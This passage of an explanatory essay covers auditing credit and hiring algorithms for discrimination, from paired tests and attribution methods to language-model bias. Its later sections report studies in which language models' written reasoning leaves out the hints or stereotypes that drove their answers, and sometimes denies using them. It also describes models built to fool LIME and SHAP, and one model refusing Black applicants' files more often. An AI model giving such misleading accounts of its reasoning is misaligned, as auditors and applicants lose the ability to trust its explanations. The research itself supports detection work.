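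The ratio also doesn't show what caused a gap or whether the lender can justify it. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's website, finds that measurable differences in risk, such as credit scores and debt, explain most of the racial gap in American mortgage refusals. One or two percentage points remain, and risk factors that the researchers could not observe explain at least some of that remainder. This is good evidence that lenders mostly treat similar files alike, but it doesn't test whether the files are equally accurate for all applicants. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants.

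### Submitting paired applications

Government economists developed paired tests in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms*. Later researchers sent employers equally good résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. When actors apply in person, no two differ only in race. A model is easier to test, because a tester can submit the same form twice with one answer changed. Collier's swap at St George's was a test of this kind with a single pair.

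A larger test might start with 1,000 applications. The tester makes two versions of each, one with a white applicant and one with a Black applicant, and submits them separately. Suppose the tool approves both applicants in 800 pairs, refuses both in 120, approves only the white applicant in 60, and approves only the Black applicant in 20. It has approved 860 white applicants and 820 Black applicants, a gap of four percentage points. The 920 pairs with matching decisions show no effect of race. If race made no difference, the other 80 should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 60 to 20 less than once in 10,000 tests.

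The result of a test can depend on which applications the tester submits. Household's seven points for race changed the decision only for applicants close to the cut-off. A tester who submitted only excellent applications would have seen the company approve all of them and might have concluded that it ignored race.

The choice of which detail to change matters more. In Alder, where the bank's model uses only postcode, the bank approves 90 percent of Greens and 10 percent of Blues. A tester who changes "Green" to "Blue" on 1,000 forms but leaves the postcodes alone will see no decisions change, although comparing approval rates would reveal the gap. If the tester changes the postcodes instead, decisions change, but they also change in Birch, where a factory closure makes postcode a real sign of risk. The test correctly measures postcode's effect in both cities, but it doesn't show why postcode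 predicts default.

### How many applications a test needs

The ten applicants in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage story are enough to show that a complete division by race is unlikely to be chance, as long as they really are equally qualified. Suppose five are white and five Black, and the algorithm accepts five people. There are 252 ways to choose five people from ten, so a choice made without regard to race would select all five white applicants once in 252 times. If the algorithm instead accepted four white applicants and one Black applicant, the evidence would be weak, because chance produces a split at least that favorable to the white applicants about one time in ten.

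Most real gaps are partial, and finding them takes many more people. A standard formula for the number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true approval rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. To tell 60 percent approval from 50 percent, an auditor needs 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Telling 55 percent from 50 percent takes about 1,560 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample.

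Testing with paired applications takes far fewer applications because the two applicants in each pair differ only in the detail being tested. Suppose changing the race turns ten of every 100 approvals into refusals and never does the reverse. Six differing pairs would all go the same way by chance only once in 32 times, and with about 80 pairs the tester has an 80 percent chance of finding at least six that differ.

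### When nobody recorded race

An auditor comparing approval rates by race needs to know each applicant's race, but American credit-card and car lenders are generally not allowed to ask for it. Regulators have therefore estimated it from surnames and addresses. Suppose 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40 percent are white, which makes the odds that she is Black 1.5 to 1. If her neighborhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 percent. This calculation assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

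*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed how estimating people's group membership can distort a measured gap between groups. In its example, 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group live in a rich neighborhood, and the numbers are reversed in a poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70 and 30 percent, a gap of 40 percentage points. But an auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighborhood counts all 100 approved people as advantaged and all 100 refused people as disadvantaged, and reports a gap of 100 points.

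The auditor could instead count each person in the rich neighborhood as 0.7 of an advantaged applicant and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. This gives the correct 40 points here, but it fails when a lender treats neighbors differently. Suppose a lender approves every white applicant and refuses every Black applicant in an evenly mixed neighborhood. An auditor who has only addresses would count every applicant as half white and half Black, calculate a 50 percent approval rate for both groups, and miss the discrimination.

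Chen and colleagues tried both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. When they used only addresses, assigning each person to the more likely group overstated the racial gaps, and the fractional method understated them. Assigning people only when the probability was at least 90 percent left out 63 percent of applicants and made the overstatement worse. An auditor can report both estimates, but the true gap may not lie between them. A federal regulator used estimates of race from surnames and addresses to support a $98 million penalty against a car lender.

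### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and Banking Dive reports that her credit score was higher than his. He blamed a "black box". Other couples, including one of Apple's founders and his wife, reported similar experiences. But comparing a husband and wife is a poor paired test, because their credit histories can differ in many ways.

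The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the decisions. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. The bank could also explain every decision in the complaints the department received. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

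The large sample makes this strong evidence that the bank treated similar files alike, but it is weaker evidence that the card was fair to women. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, wives will have thinner credit files, and a regression that compares people with the same credit history removes that difference before measuring any gap. The department's account of the regression doesn't include approval rates for men and women, so readers can't tell how large the gap was before the adjustment. The department wrote that credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed modernizing.

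Hansson's complaint about opacity held up better. The model was opaque to customers, since a customer-service agent could not explain the credit limits, but the bank later explained its decisions to the regulator.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars New York City employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates by race, by sex and by combinations of the two, then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, and the employer must publish a summary. The law doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

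Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of these audits, all they could find up to November 2024. Many applicants had not stated their race or sex, which can hide a failure. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejects 40 of another 50 women who did not state their sex, the true selection rate for women is 37 percent and the ratio is 0.73.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers often use a much higher cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

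An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 13 separate audit reports. As Gerchick and colleagues summarize it, 96 percent of the ratios in those reports were above 0.8. This result offers limited reassurance because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law requires them to publish. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and a company can conclude that its own tool does neither. Employers with bad results have an obvious reason to reach that conclusion. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98 percent use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

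In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's agency had found one. The city has promised improvements.

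### Testing language models

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions written in ordinary words, are well suited to paired tests. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and wrote six versions of each, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, about the same effect as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. Among applicants with low scores, the gap was 13.3 points. All eight models tested, which were among the most advanced in April 2024, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

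A lender would be unlikely to state an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested less direct signals. Distinctively Black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 1.3 points. Moving the applicant from the city with the smallest Black share of the population in a state to the city with the largest raised the interest rate by 0.06 percentage points but made no statistically significant difference to approvals. These figures are a better guide than the 8.5 points to what might happen in practice, though names and cities may also suggest things besides race. When the application gave no racial signal, the model's interest rates showed no racial gap after the researchers accounted for credit risk.

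One model, Claude 3 Opus, often declined to answer. It gave a usable reply to nearly all applications from white applicants but to only 74 percent of those from Black applicants. An auditor who counted only the usable replies would miss this difference.

A model that reads people's writing can pick up their race from it, even when race is left off the form. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning. They asked the models what the writer was like, what job the writer might have, and how a court should treat them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When told that the writer was accused of a crime, the models chose conviction for 68.7 percent of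 the African American English texts and 62.1 percent of the standard ones. When told that the writer had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7 percent of the African American English texts and 22.8 percent of the standard ones.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favorable adjectives when asked directly about African Americans. Their developers had trained them on people's ratings of their answers, which seems to have improved what they said about Black people without changing how they judged African American English. Larger models showed less prejudice when a prompt mentioned race but more when it only implied race. A test that changes the word "Black" to "white" could therefore miss the prejudice in such a model. The percentages do not predict real verdicts, since no court would decide a case on a single tweet, but the direction of the bias was consistent. Hofmann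 and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

More recent results are mixed. In November 2026 Agarwal and colleagues published a test of four small open models on 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair described the same applicant's finances, but one placed the home in a neighborhood with a large minority population and the other in a mostly white one. Three models refused the applications for minority neighborhoods more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of applications for Hispanic neighborhoods and 34 percent for the matched white neighborhoods. The fourth model, from the French company Mistral, treated the two versions almost identically.

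These gaps probably overstate what a model would do with an address alone, because each application stated the neighborhood's minority percentage. The neighborhoods' relative incomes could also differ slightly within a pair. Real lenders had refused every application in the test, which helps in finding borderline cases but makes the sample unrepresentative of ordinary applicants.

The two mortgage studies also disagree about whether telling a model to avoid bias works. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank by about 60 percent. Agarwal and colleagues found that similar instructions, including ones to ignore the neighborhood, did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. A lender would have to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it. None of these experiments tested the much stronger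 models of late 2026, and Hofmann and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that greater capability removes the problem.

### What more access would add

If Ruth's bank let a tester submit forms and see the scores, nine well-chosen forms would be enough to work out how many points each answer adds or subtracts. If the bank returned only yes or no, the tester could still try all 108 combinations of answers. A network with 50 yes-or-no features has more than a thousand trillion combinations, which is too many to try, so a tester could prove that the network discriminates by finding an example but couldn't rule discrimination out.

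Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documents and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that stronger access is sometimes necessary but argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because queries show how the system actually behaves.

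With the weights, an auditor could check whether the numbers inside a network differ between Black and white applicants. If no method could distinguish the groups using those numbers, this would be much better evidence that the network ignores race than any list of queries. In lending, the check would rarely give such a clear answer because, as Datta and colleagues observed, almost any large set of features reveals race, whether or not the decision depends on it.

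Some faults are visible only in the training data. The hospital model in Obermeyer and colleagues' study treated medical costs as a measure of illness, which nobody could have discovered by changing one input at a time. The researchers needed the label the model was trained to predict and the patients' health records. Source code is often less useful than people expect. Sandvig and colleagues point out that a modern program is unlikely to contain a line that singles out applicants who aren't white, and that its behavior depends on the data it runs on.

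Even black-box testing can be legally risky without the firm's consent. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues warned that researchers who used automated fake accounts could violate a website's terms and perhaps American computer-crime law. They preferred to recruit many people to use a site and report what they saw. That works for search results but is harder for loans, because people are reluctant to share their financial records and lying on a loan application can be a crime.

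Firms object that auditors with deeper access could leak trade secrets. While lobbying on the European Union's AI law in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Sandvig and colleagues' doubts about code lend this some support, but Google's claim is not a reason to deny auditors the weights or the training data. Casper and colleagues note that financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already handle secrets under strict rules. A firm could let auditors run tests on its own servers without copying the model, or have them work in a secure room on its premises. The same arrangements could protect applicants' private records.

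Firms also worry that people will game a tool once they know how it works. This is a serious problem for websites that fight spam. In 2014, when Reddit still published most of its code, it kept part of its voting system secret to prevent this. The problem is less serious in lending. An applicant who learns that late payments lower her score and starts paying on time has done what the bank wants, and if she claims to own her home, the bank can check. This worry also doesn't justify refusing an auditor who is bound to secrecy. Developers can game tests too. Casper and colleagues warn that they can correct a model's answers to known test cases without fixing the underlying fault, so an auditor has good reason to keep some test applications secret from the firm.

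## Why explanations of a model may not show discrimination

Suppose that in a bank's records, all renters live in the Riverside postcode and all homeowners live in Hilltop. The renters default more often, so the fitting program lowers their scores by 20 points. It can take off 20 points for renting, 20 for living in Riverside, or ten for each. All three scorecards give every borrower in the records the same score, so they fit equally well and lead to the same decisions. But if a refused applicant asks why, the bank will name her housing, her postcode or both, depending on which scorecard the program happened to produce. If postcode is a proxy for race, a scorecard that takes off points for postcode will look discriminatory, while one that takes them off only for renting will not, even though both refuse the same people.

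The scorecards give different results only for someone who rents in Hilltop, and the records contain nobody like that. Real features seldom match perfectly, but many overlap, so a builder can often shift weight from one to another with little effect on accuracy. An auditor can see where the weight ended up in a scorecard, but for a large neural network she needs a method for working out what the model relies on.

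### LIME and Shapley values

The usual method is feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. The two best-known versions, LIME and SHAP, work on any model, because they only change the inputs and record the outputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe both as ways of fitting a simple model g that imitates a complicated model f in the neighborhood of one person. The simple model is the one that minimizes

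Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Each x′ is an altered copy of the person's application, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in g. To explain Ruth's refusal, LIME would create many variations of her form, run the bank's network on all of them, and fit a weighted sum to the resulting scores, with the closest variations counting most. The explanation is the weights of that sum, which are in effect a small scorecard valid only for people much like her.

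LIME's designers chose the penalty and the measure of closeness by rule of thumb. SHAP bases them on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among players who had cooperated. Here the players are features. The Shapley value of feature i in a model with n features is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have values taken from other people. The last bracket is the change in that average when feature i also takes the applicant's value. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which the features can be filled in.

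With two features there are only two orders, so each feature's value is the average of two changes. Suppose a lender's network unlawfully uses sex as well as housing, and predicts these risks of default for four equally large groups of applicants:

| | Rents | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 2% |
| Men | 16% | 14% |

The average prediction is 13 percent. For a woman who rents, filling in only her sex gives 11 percent, filling in only her housing gives 18 percent, and filling in both gives 20 percent. The Shapley values are therefore

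sex: ½ × (11 − 13) + ½ × (20 − 18) = 0

housing: ½ × (18 − 13) + ½ × (20 − 11) = 7

Shapley values always add up to the difference between a prediction and the average, which is seven points for this applicant. Her sex gets a value of exactly zero because the disadvantage for women who rent cancels out the advantage for women who own their homes. Yet if the lender's limit is 18 percent, it refuses her and would have accepted a man who gave the same answers. A tester who changed "woman" to "man" on her form would have found this discrimination with one query.

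### When features overlap

Suppose now that a model ignores postcode and predicts a risk of 20 percent for renters and 10 percent for owners. Half the applicants rent and, as in the bank's records, all the renters and none of the owners live in Riverside. A renter's prediction is therefore five points above the average of 15 percent. One version of the method fills in missing features from randomly chosen people, and it credits all five points to housing and none to postcode. Another version fills them in only from people who match the applicant on the features already known. Because everyone in Riverside rents, filling in the postcode alone raises the average prediction to 20 percent, so this version credits 2.5 points to each feature.

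Both calculations are correct. Random filling-in measures which input the model uses, but it requires predictions for renters in Hilltop, and the records contain none. Matching avoids such predictions, but it gives the same answer whether the model uses only housing, only postcode, or both. A bank could therefore cite a respectable method to report either that its model relies on postcode or that it does not.

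When many features overlap, each gets only a little of the credit. Suppose a network raises a typical Blue's predicted risk by eight percentage points through 20 weak clues to his group, such as the shops he uses and the make of his phone. Each clue contributes 0.4 points, while a recent late payment contributes three. A chart of the attributions puts the late payment at the top and the clues far below it, although the clues together add more than twice as much to his predicted risk. If the auditor deletes one of the clues and refits the model, almost nothing changes.

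*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing a prediction to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributing it to groups of features can succeed where this fails. The Blue applicant's clues would then appear as one item worth eight points. But somebody has to decide which features to group, and finding the ones that correlate with being Blue requires records of who is Blue.

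With such records, the auditor could also add up the attributions for Blues and for Greens. Each person's attributions sum to his prediction minus the average prediction, so the difference between the two groups' average totals equals the gap between their average predictions. The attributions divide this gap among the features, but she could have measured the gap itself without any explanation method. The division may help her decide what to repair, but it doesn't show whether the gap is justified. For example, the bank's models in Alder and Birch are identical, so every explanation is the same for both, even though postcode stands in for group only in Alder. That difference is in the repayment records, and nobody can find it by studying the model alone.

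### A proof about the limits of attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of feature attribution methods can do no better than guessing at some of the questions people use them to answer. The class includes SHAP and any other method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output for a person minus its average output over a comparison set. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

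In a model that uses only income, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's predicted risk minus the average. If both are 13 percent, the attribution is zero, whether another $100 a month would cut her risk to 8 percent or make no difference. The attribution compares her with other people, but she wants to know how her risk would change if her own income changed.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen in any class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For any two ways a model might behave near an applicant, there are models that behave in those ways and give the feature the same attribution. A model's behavior far from the applicant can bring the average to whatever value is needed. In their notation,

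specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose an auditor uses attributions to decide whether a model responds to postcode. If she can guarantee to catch 80 percent of the models that do, she cannot guarantee to clear more than 20 percent of those that do not. She could do as well by ignoring the attributions and accusing 80 percent of models at random.

This is a worst-case result, and it does not cover simple weighted sums, for which most methods give the right answer. The methods might also work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on networks trained on eight standard datasets. They checked how well each method could tell whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and a similar method did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that use only inputs close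 to the applicant's own, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of features, but no method did well on images.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with the relevant feature changed. For discrimination, this amounts to the paired test, which is older than any of these methods. Changing one of the 20 clues to a Blue's group moves his prediction by only 0.4 points, so the tester has to change all 20 together.

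### Explanations built to mislead

A dishonest bank can hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP because these methods query a model with altered applications, many of which look unlike any real person's. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated when given real people's data but not when given artificial data. One was designed to label defendants in the Broward County data as high risk if they were Black and as low risk otherwise. When LIME was used to explain the disguised model, it ranked a meaningless invented feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test set. SHAP did so for 84 percent of them. In German credit data, a disguised model that used only sex to make its real decisions appeared to depend on the size of the loan payments relative to income in 91 percent of LIME's explanations and 85 percent of SHAP's.

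Disguising the model to fool SHAP changed some of its decisions. In the Broward data, it made the decision its builders intended for 91 percent of people. An auditor could still detect the discrimination by counting the real decisions by race, which would show that the model marked nearly all Black defendants as high risk and hardly anyone else. The experiment is a strong reason not to let a lender replace that count with explanations.

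In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied how a company could keep its unfair model and show the public a short list of if-then rules that supposedly summarizes it. They trained a model on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among the people who were to receive the explanation, the model's rate of favorable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They then used a program to search for rule lists that imitated the model but had a smaller gap. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. For a model predicting reoffending in Broward County, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the model and 8 in the rule list, which agreed with the model on 74.8 percent of people.

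An auditor should reject a summary that disagrees with the model on a quarter of cases. A summary that agrees on 90.8 percent of cases still leaves more than enough disagreements to hide discrimination. If the groups are the same size, reducing a gap between them from 13 points to 5.8 requires changing only 3.6 percent of all decisions. A summary that matched the model in 96 percent of cases could therefore leave out more than half of the gap.

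An explanation of a decision about one person is easier to distort, because it has to be right about only that decision. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and for whom the most similar people in the data showed a clear gap between men and women. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model but showed no gap among those similar people.

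A bank can also mislead an applicant by choosing which true explanation to give. Ruth would have got her loan if she had lived at her address for one more year, been in her job for more than five years, owned a house, or had an income above $5,000. Each of these correctly explains her score of 55. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favors one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group. It could instead tell her only that she would have got it with twice her income, and she would have no way of knowing what the bank had left out.

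### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin concludes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that institutions should use readable models from the start. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, she argues, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. A user who knows that an explanation is right 90 percent of the time doesn't know whether their own case is in the other 10 percent.

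Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's decisions well and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. For example, a tool that uses only age and criminal record may give higher scores to Black defendants. A formula that includes race will match those scores well, which may lead someone to conclude wrongly that the tool uses race. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake with its regression on COMPAS scores. If she is right, explanations can falsely suggest discrimination as well as hide it.

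Her answer to the charge that readable models are less accurate begins with three rules. A program called CORELS found them in the Broward County data. They predict an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses
- anyone with more than three earlier offenses.

The rules predict no arrest for everybody else. Rudin reports that they are as accurate as COMPAS, with similar error rates. CORELS finds the list that minimizes the share of mistakes plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a rule stays on the list only if it reduces the share of mistakes by at least one percentage point.

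Rudin reports that readable models also performed as well as opaque ones on credit data from a 2018 contest held by FICO. The contest asked entrants to build an opaque model to predict default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so anyone can look at the income curve and see how an income of $4,200 affects the score.

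Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many different models can often predict almost equally well from a limited set of records, as the scorecards for Riverside and Hilltop do. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can read, though this is not guaranteed for any particular task. She limits her claim about accuracy mainly to records whose features already mean something, such as the number of late payments.

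Alcarva's results from Southern Europe suggest the opposite, since his neural network was almost six points more accurate than a logistic regression. But logistic regression is not the strongest readable model. It may have been less accurate because it fits straight lines where the data have curves, and an additive model can fit curves. A lender that wants to justify an opaque model should compare it with the strongest readable one.

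Rudin suggests turning this into a rule that bans opaque models for certain serious decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal more strictly, requiring the user to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely if ever be allowed. This is very hard to prove, because failing to find a readable model doesn't show that none exists. Rudin's weaker alternative is more practical. It would require any organization that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

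However, even a simple type of model can be hard to read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) points out that a weighted sum with very many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He asks whether a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and whether each part of it has a plain meaning. Ruth's scorecard passes both tests. A logistic regression with 800 features fails the first, and also the second if its features are complicated combinations of other numbers.

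A model's weights may mislead even when anyone can read them. In Lipton's example, the weight of vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without these, vaccination may seem to raise the risk, presumably because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often. The weight of income in the earlier lending example likewise depended on whether the model included group membership.

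Rudin would accept much of this, since she says people can keep only about seven things in mind at once and wants models small enough to stay within that limit. She and Lipton differ more over accuracy. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to reassure people. He notes that a transparent model might win doctors' trust in the short term and still get in the way of better care.

A readable model can also discriminate. Household's scorecard explicitly gave points for race, and a postcode rule in Alder would fit on one line. The three CORELS rules explicitly use sex and depend heavily on age. Readability helps people see what they are arguing about. A defendant can challenge a rule about men aged 18 to 20 without hiring a statistician, but he can't learn from the rule why young men are arrested more often.

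### Reasons written by language models

Lipton compares misleading explanations to the way people justify their own decisions. Admissions officers may credit an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race. Language models can produce any number of such justifications. A model asked to decide on a loan can write several paragraphs of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. This text looks like the explanation that the bank in the mortgage story could not provide, but it is useful as an explanation only if it includes the factors that determined the answer.

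In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position, and that their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and defended whatever they had chosen. Turpin and colleagues also described pairs of people from different social groups, gave some weak evidence about each, and asked the models which person had done something. The models' answers fit stereotypes, but their explanations cited the evidence and didn't mention the stereotypes.

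Newer models write much longer reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them to reason well. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints such as "the answer is C" to questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent, as Barez and colleagues report. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint while writing that they saw none.

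Researchers dispute what these tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues agree that such tests may overstate the problem, and that an explanation need not describe every internal step. For an audit, though, a missing factor matters a great deal if changing it would change the decision. A loan refusal letter that omits the applicant's race is misleading if a white applicant with the same file would have got the loan, even if everything in the letter is true.

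Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for hiring discrimination that models' explanations leave out. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every request included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple versions of the test, there was almost no gap in interview rates between groups. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when they added the name, location and published culture statement of a real company, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2 points to 11.

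The gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bowen and colleagues had found the opposite for race when they tested language models on mortgages, so one can't know the direction of a model's bias without testing it on the task in question. Bias in either direction is unlawful for an employer who wants to treat applicants alike.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for key words and had another model review it, and found no case in which race or sex featured as a reason. They also checked the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either. They suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to reach the answer. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can decide without writing out any steps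 and still produce a plausible justification.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such unstated factors. Their program has a language model read 30 sample applications and propose factors that might affect the decision. The program then writes two versions of many applications, with and without each factor, and counts how often the tested model's decision changes in each direction. It reports a factor if the changes go mostly one way and the tested model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed.

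In one test across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases in which religion had changed the outcome. For one applicant, it called the debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one version of the application but said in the other that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. In hiring, the unstated preferences among the seven models tested again favored women and Black applicants, by about three to five points.

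The search also found factors that nobody had thought to test, such as how formally an applicant writes. Some of these may be legitimate, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not. The program also discarded many factors because the models' written reasoning cited them, so that reasoning reveals a good deal. An auditor can use it to find things to test, but cannot conclude that a model is fair just because its reasoning shows no sign of discrimination.

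### Looking inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study its calculations directly. Barez and colleagues describe how Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate, from something like a table of remembered sums, with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Tracing the calculation showed that this explanation was false, which no one could have learned from the text alone.

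Karvonen and Marks used internal evidence to remove discrimination. As a language model reads a résumé, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. They then corrected every new list v by the formula

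v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the list lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The formula moves every candidate to the midpoint along that direction and does not change the rest of the list. They did the same for sex, at every layer of the network.

In the open models they repaired, the gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below one. The repair also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white one. They had derived the direction for race from an unrelated set of invented cases, so removing it should have made little difference if the colleges had affected the decisions only through their prestige or location. The repair lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

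An auditor can use the same operation to remove the model's representation of race, run the same applications again, and see which decisions change. Unlike swapping names, this can detect the effect of race that the model has inferred from a college or a style of writing. But the method removes only information along a single direction, and a network may also store information about race in other forms. It also requires the model's weights, which a bank that rents a commercial model doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two sexes, and their applications mostly lacked job descriptions.

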